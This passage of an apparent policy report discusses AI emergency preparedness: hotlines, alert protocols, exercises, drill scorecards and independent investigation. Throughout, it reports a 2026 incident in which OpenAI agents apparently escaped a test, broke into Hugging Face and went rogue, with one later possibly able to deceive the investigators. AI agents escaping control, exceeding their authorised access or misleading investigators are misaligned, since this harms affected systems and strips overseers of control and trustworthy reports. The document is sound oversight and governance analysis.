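2. Monitoring and early warning: developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, while cloud providers look for copies of a model running without permission.
3. Response and rescue: the developer restricts or suspends the model and reports to regulators.
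4. Recovery and reconstruction: everyone involved reviews what went wrong and rehearses for the next time.

In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines follow the four phases and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They are not law, and most of China's AI rules still concern content and data security more than catastrophe.

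In the 2025 paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and colleagues proposed fitting developers' safety frameworks into this system. These frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and commit the developer to particular safeguards if tests find them. China already requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. The paper proposes making registration depend on having a safety framework and passing tests for catastrophic risks.

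This would warn officials while a model was still in testing, and it would need few new institutions. But Zhang and colleagues accept that the frameworks mainly serve the first two phases, and compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An incident commander also needs ways to respond once an emergency has begun. Voluntary adoption is limited too. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none has done so, and neither have several Western signatories.

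In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cyber response centre warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Because Chinese officials can instruct a large state sector, they can limit a product there without the legal arguments that followed the American order of June 2026. They have less control over private users and foreign copies, and they too depend on someone at a lower level reporting the problem.

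### What governments have in place

The most recent comparison of national preparations came out in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, graded 24 countries on 22 measures, using public information up to the end of August. The table gives the share of countries with what they call relatively stable arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
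|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Detecting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Coordinating agencies, with dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

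At most seven of the countries are therefore ready to warn one another and practise together, even by this fairly generous standard. More than half participate steadily in international bodies, so the main shortage is of working arrangements, not meetings.

The grades need some caution. Each measure combines several things, so the 40% is not the share of countries with an emergency plan for AI. The study relies on public information, so it misses classified plans, and it leaves out military AI. Thirteen of the countries are rich and only three are in the lower income groups, so a wider sample might well look worse. The study comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, although one of its three leaders works at Cambridge. The study's practical suggestions are modest and sensible: common fields for incident reports, specialist contact points in each country,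 criteria for escalating, and deadlines for replying.

### A global coordinator

The 2023 interim report of a UN advisory body on AI listed coordinating emergency responses among the tasks for international governance. The body's final report in 2024 did not recommend creating an international AI agency, but suggested that countries might need one if the risks became more serious.

The best argument for a UN role is that most countries have no frontier developer and do not belong to the smaller international groups, so they would hear about an emergency last. A neutral office can also carry messages between governments that are not speaking to each other. But the UN has no engineers inside AI companies and no legal power over them. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A UN coordinator could not command a response, and it would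 be a mistake to design one to do so. Like the IAEA's emergency centre for radiation, it could keep the list of contacts, answer the telephone at any hour and relay warnings.

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Emergency response is not on that list, and a framework without it would leave the problem of command unresolved. Guterres leaves office at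 the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which may compete with the UN. If it and a Western group kept separate contact lists, a warning sent to one list might not reach the contacts on the other.

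#### The Paris Call

Two weeks before the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded a group of governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as "essential" to stop risks from cascading. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning.

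The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for an alert and do not specify who would receive one. Elsewhere in the text, developers make the firmest promise for a responder, which is to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would have covered OpenAI's test runs in July.

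The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It is still useful because the two developers behind the year's best-known incidents have accepted in principle that they should share alerts, so officials can now ask them for contact numbers.

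### Why a warning can be dangerous

A government that warns a rival about an AI emergency reveals information the rival could use. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had broken out of a sealed test, Chinese officials would learn that such a model existed and roughly what it could do. The network addresses in the warning might reveal how American agencies monitor traffic. If the danger was an unpatched software flaw, the recipient could exploit it.

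Staying silent is also dangerous, because an AI accident can look like an attack, as the July intrusion did to Hugging Face. If the same agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, its security staff would have seen skilled hacking from American servers, and many of them would have suspected an American intelligence agency.

A call helps, but an attacker could also call and pretend that the attack was an accident. Suppose that officials think at first that there is a 30% chance of an accident. They expect a government that had caused an accident to call 90% of the time, and an attacker to use the same story 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) After the call, the chance that it was an accident is:

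(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%

Suppose the caller also hands over the agent's addresses and the stolen passwords it is using. An attacker would rarely do this, perhaps 2% of the time. If a government that had caused an accident would still do it 90% of the time, the chance of an accident rises to about 95%. The useful details in a warning are the ones that the recipient can check and an attacker would not want to give. They also help the recipient stop the agent, and they reveal little about how the model works.

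### A minimal hotline

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council using the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither announcement defined an incident. The two governments also planned a dialogue on risks and benefits for November.

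ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications. This matters because a crisis line is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Nuclear hotlines and warning agreements offer some practical guidance. The 1963 line between Washington and Moscow carried typed messages, not speech, so that each side had an exact text to translate. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. However, a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the news did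 not reach the Russian radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the Russians worked out that the rocket was harmless.

A minimal protocol for AI would fit on two pages. The times below are suggestions.

| Part | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Who answers | A duty officer in each capital, day and night, who may acknowledge a message and alert network defenders without asking a superior |
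| When to call | An AI system is beyond its developer's control, somebody has stolen a dangerous model, or an agent has entered systems in the other country |
| First message | Within an hour of the duty officer learning of the incident, in writing, in both languages, even if the cause is unknown |
| Reply | An acknowledgement within 15 minutes, and within four hours an answer on whether the other side sees the same signs |
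| Evidence | At least one detail that the recipient can check, plus codes agreed beforehand to prove who is calling |
| Limits | No duty to reveal how the model works or how the sender detected the incident; the message is not an admission of legal fault |
| Upkeep | A test message every day, and a fixed time for the next update during an incident |

The threshold for calling should be low, so that a call isn't taken as an admission of fault or a sign of crisis. If the officers on each end use the line for several minor incidents a year, they will know one another's habits when a serious one happens.

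A first message might read: "At 02:10 UTC an AI agent from an American company's test reached the internet. It may have entered hospital networks in your country. It was not acting for our government. The company has stopped the test, but we do not know whether copies remain. Please block the four addresses below and save your logs. We will write again at 04:00 UTC." Both requests are specific, and the recipient can carry them out under its own law. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a message sent from Washington at 10 p.m. (03:00 UTC) would reach Beijing at 11 a.m. The full answer would be due four hours later, at 2 a.m. in Washington, and someone there would need to be awake to read it.

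## Rehearsing and reviewing the response

A government can check whether its duty officer answers at 2 a.m. by calling at that hour. Testing a whole command structure takes more work. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers sit in one room and talk through an unfolding scenario. This is inexpensive and quickly exposes disagreements about who is in charge. In a functional exercise, people work from their usual desks and call and email one another in real time, which also reveals wrong phone numbers, incompatible software and key people on leave. After an exercise or a real emergency, somebody writes an after-action report on what worked and what failed. Disaster agencies have run exercises and written these reports for decades, but they have often failed to fix the serious faults they found.

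### Three accurate warnings

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and volunteer groups spent eight days planning how they would respond if Hurricane Pam, an imaginary slow-moving storm of Category 3 on a scale of five, hit New Orleans. In the scenario, the city flooded, 67,000 people died and at least 200,000 needed evacuation after the storm, according to the chapter *Hurricane Pam* in the Senate committee's report on Hurricane Katrina.

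Planners normally write a plan before testing it, but the organisers of Pam had only six weeks, so they ran the exercise first and wrote the plan from its notes. FEMA thought the proposal too expensive, and the organisers cut evacuation before landfall, which officials believed other plans had covered. A contractor produced a 120-page draft within two weeks, but FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants to travel to a follow-up session that September.

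The group working on transport did not meet until late July 2005. It judged the planning for buses and passengers less than 10% complete. It wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm, but no level of government arranged for the buses or drivers. FEMA received the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina.

The exercise still helped. Rescuers followed its plan to take people by boat or helicopter to the nearest high ground, and doctors used triage centres designed during the exercise. But many of the people rescued then waited for days without food, water or a ride out. State and local officials told a Senate hearing that ideas from Pam had reduced the damage, while Senator Susan Collins blamed delays and budget cuts for the unfinished work, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

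Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. More than 950 people took part from their usual offices, and the exercise was organised around four simulated COBR meetings. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) judged the command structure sound, but concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons and suggested that the appropriate organisations review them and decide whether they needed to act.

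The government set up a board in March 2017 to carry out the work. That August a senior official warned that nobody had committed enough resources to it. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union took staff away. By January 2020 the programme was two years behind, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

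Cygnus also began too late in its imaginary pandemic for anyone to practise stopping the virus. A smaller exercise that February, called Alice, had come closer. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone.

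Crimson Contagion, a four-day American exercise in August 2019, simulated a new strain of influenza and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), HHS, the health department, was supposed to lead but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. A pandemic would probably not make FEMA's disaster fund available. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems and each briefed the White House, so participants could not tell which briefing was official.

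Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, asked the participants to work through the findings "collectively" and set no deadline. The report came out in January 2020, with instructions to share it only with people who needed to know. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. Five months was too short to build mask factories, but HHS and FEMA could have agreed on a single briefing for the White House in an afternoon.

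### Giving each fault an owner

In all three cases, no one person had the power, the money and a deadline to fix the problem. Louisiana could have paid the $15,000 itself, as the Senate committee pointed out, but nobody was responsible for the buses. The British board's deadline slipped by a year. HHS could not order other departments to fix the problems found in the exercise.

The problem went well beyond Crimson Contagion. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 interagency exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019. It examined 19 after-action reports from exercises and real incidents and identified more than 500 findings. The agencies did not routinely work together to follow up on the results or look for shared causes.

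People can easily agree with a recommendation such as "improve coordination with cloud providers" and then forget it. A more useful version might read: "By 1 March the head of operations will sign an agreement with our three cloud providers on who may disconnect a customer at night. The $40,000 cost will come from this year's budget. An outside evaluator will test the agreement in April."

Britain has moved partway towards this. The Inquiry's recommendations came with deadlines of three, six and 12 months, according to the law firm Harper Macleod, and the UK Government tracks its commitments on a dashboard. In a June 2025 update, the government marked the recommendation on preparedness reports as closed, but not those on holding regular exercises or publishing their findings (UK Government, 2025). Ministers had already sidestepped the proposal Hallett called the most important, an independent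 body for emergency preparedness (Markson, 2025), so the government largely judges its own progress.

The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and acknowledged that exercises are costly and distract ministers. That interval is too long for AI, because a developer may replace its models and half its on-call staff within a year. Emergency planners could make short test calls every month and run one functional exercise a year.

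### AI exercises so far

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise that September, at the offices of the AI company Scale AI in San Francisco, simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used both to write its 2025 playbook, but the playbook does not record how long participants took to share a warning or whether they agreed on who was in charge. Both exercises concerned cybersecurity, so they did little to test how a developer would respond to losing control of its own model.

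The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rehearsed an AI emergency at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), an attendee, Peter Huang, describes finding "no plan, no manual" for any of it and doubts that anybody could write a plan that covered every such crisis.

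IST's scenario was a good test because players did not know at first whether anything had happened. Cygnus skipped that uncertainty by starting in week seven, and an AI exercise that opens with a confirmed rogue agent would skip it too. But IST's short account omits how long the teams took to decide, who took command and which containment measures they chose, so other planners can reuse the scenario but not compare results.

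Companies have been more secretive. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company published who took part or what it found.

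Much of the companies' planning concerns public anger and what Congress might do, and they are mainly trying to educate lawmakers. This planning is reasonable, but a government can't learn from it whether anyone at a company will answer the phone. Companies could publish their response times without revealing their scenarios or any security details.

### A scorecard

An evaluator can check five things without seeing a classified plan. The table shows results for a fictional national emergency office that ran the same kind of drill twice. The targets are suggestions, not established standards, and all times are measured from the first call.

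| Measure | What counts | Target | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the duty officer | A person with authority to act answers; voicemail does not count | 15 minutes | 41 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to name a commander | Three participants, asked separately, give the same name | 30 minutes | 95 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Time to first containment | A harmless test agent, running on a real cloud service, stops | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 150 minutes |
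| Contacts who answer at 3 a.m. | They pick up, or call back within 10 minutes | 90% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Past recommendations closed | The evaluator has seen the repair work | 80% | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

The office met three of its five targets in the autumn, but it took two and a half hours to stop the agent, a delay that an average score would hide. If harm doubled every three hours, it would grow by about 80% in that time, compared with 26% if the office had met its target for stopping the agent.

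The commander was in place 70 minutes sooner in the autumn, but the time from naming a commander to stopping the agent fell only from 145 minutes to 125. The list of open recommendations could explain why. If the spring report asked for a night contact at the cloud provider and nobody arranged one, the autumn commander would have spent most of those 125 minutes looking for someone to call.

The 3 a.m. test matters because a warning often has to pass through several people. If each of three people answers 70% of the time, the chance that all three answer is:

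0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If each person has an equally reliable deputy, the chance that at least one of the pair answers is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and the chance that the message gets through all three steps rises to about 75%. These figures assume that people miss calls independently, which isn't true on a public holiday or when a phone network goes down. With only 20 contacts, the improvement from 14 answers to 18 could be luck, so the office should repeat the calls every month.

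Staff can inflate the scores from drills and reviews. People who know the date of a drill will wait by the phone, and managers may close the easy recommendations first. The evaluator should choose the date without telling the office, and report the age of the oldest open recommendation as well as the share closed. AI developers also need to take part in the drills, since they are usually the ones who can shut the system down.

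### Who investigates

After a real incident, whoever writes the report chooses which decisions to examine. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board writes it. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 because investigators inside the Transportation Department could not easily criticise the department's own aviation regulator. The board can compel documents and testimony but cannot fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines lend their engineers to an investigation, but the board writes the conclusions. Federal law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers have less reason to hold back. A full investigation can take a year or more, but the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month.

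The closest equivalent for cyberattacks was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email, and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. The board had no power to compel evidence, and some members worked for companies that competed with those it might investigate. It also had no protection from its own department. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, during its investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

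#### Six days inside OpenAI

No federal board investigated the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote its own account, for which it had CrowdStrike validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, sets out the terms:

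- The team had six days on the premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only two days, and invited the researchers back to clear up questions and give them more data.
- OpenAI set the period to study as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.
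- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The report states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.
- The team took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

The researchers praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found their report far more revealing than OpenAI's. He thought OpenAI's report showed too little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

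Under the terms, the outside team's questions were about what the agents did and why. They did not cover why people let the 27 June run continue or who approved the restart on 7 July, which is where an incident commander would most want an independent account.

The team also had too much material to read. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken their analysis. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that one of the agents they used had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the team did not think this agent had deceived them, but could not confirm this. With several months, a team could have checked more of the work by hand.

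#### A body that can insist

The critics Arnold and Llerena objected that everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR, Common Dreams reported. METR has urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

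*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give the investigation to the same agency that coordinates containment, so the agency would have to judge its own response. The U.S. Transportation Department had the same conflict before 1974. A separate investigator would be better, even though there are few AI specialists to divide between two bodies.

Until Congress creates one, developers could agree on terms with outside investigators before anything goes wrong. The investigators would choose the scope, and a neutral referee would settle disputes over what to remove. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September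 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Limits of after-action reports

Even an independent investigator knows how the emergency ended. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and asked how likely they would have thought it without knowing. Whichever outcome he gave them, they rated it as more likely than readers who were told no outcome did. A reviewer who knows about Hugging Face will likewise find the alert of 27 June more alarming than it looked that day.

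The reviewer can partly correct for this by examining other alerts the same staff cleared. If 199 of the 200 similar alerts they cleared that spring were harmless, their judgement on 27 June was normal, and the rule was at fault for relying on judgement. If 20 of the 200 turned out to be real, the staff were clearing alerts too easily.

Institutions also protect themselves. The National Academies list worries about liability and political reactions among the barriers to useful after-action reports, and note that there is no standard method for writing them. Secrecy then keeps the lessons from people who could use them. England's Local Government Association, whose members would have had to carry out much of any quarantine, did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Outside reviewers are under pressure too. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting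 investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

Finally, each emergency happens only once, so investigators cannot establish what another commander or a faster alarm would have achieved. They can get some evidence by giving two groups of on-call engineers the same first six hours of logs, with one group working under the old rules and the other under the new ones, and timing how long each takes to stop the run. The engineers should not have worked on the original incident. Some of the logs should come from days when nothing was wrong, because otherwise a group that stops every run will look like the better one.
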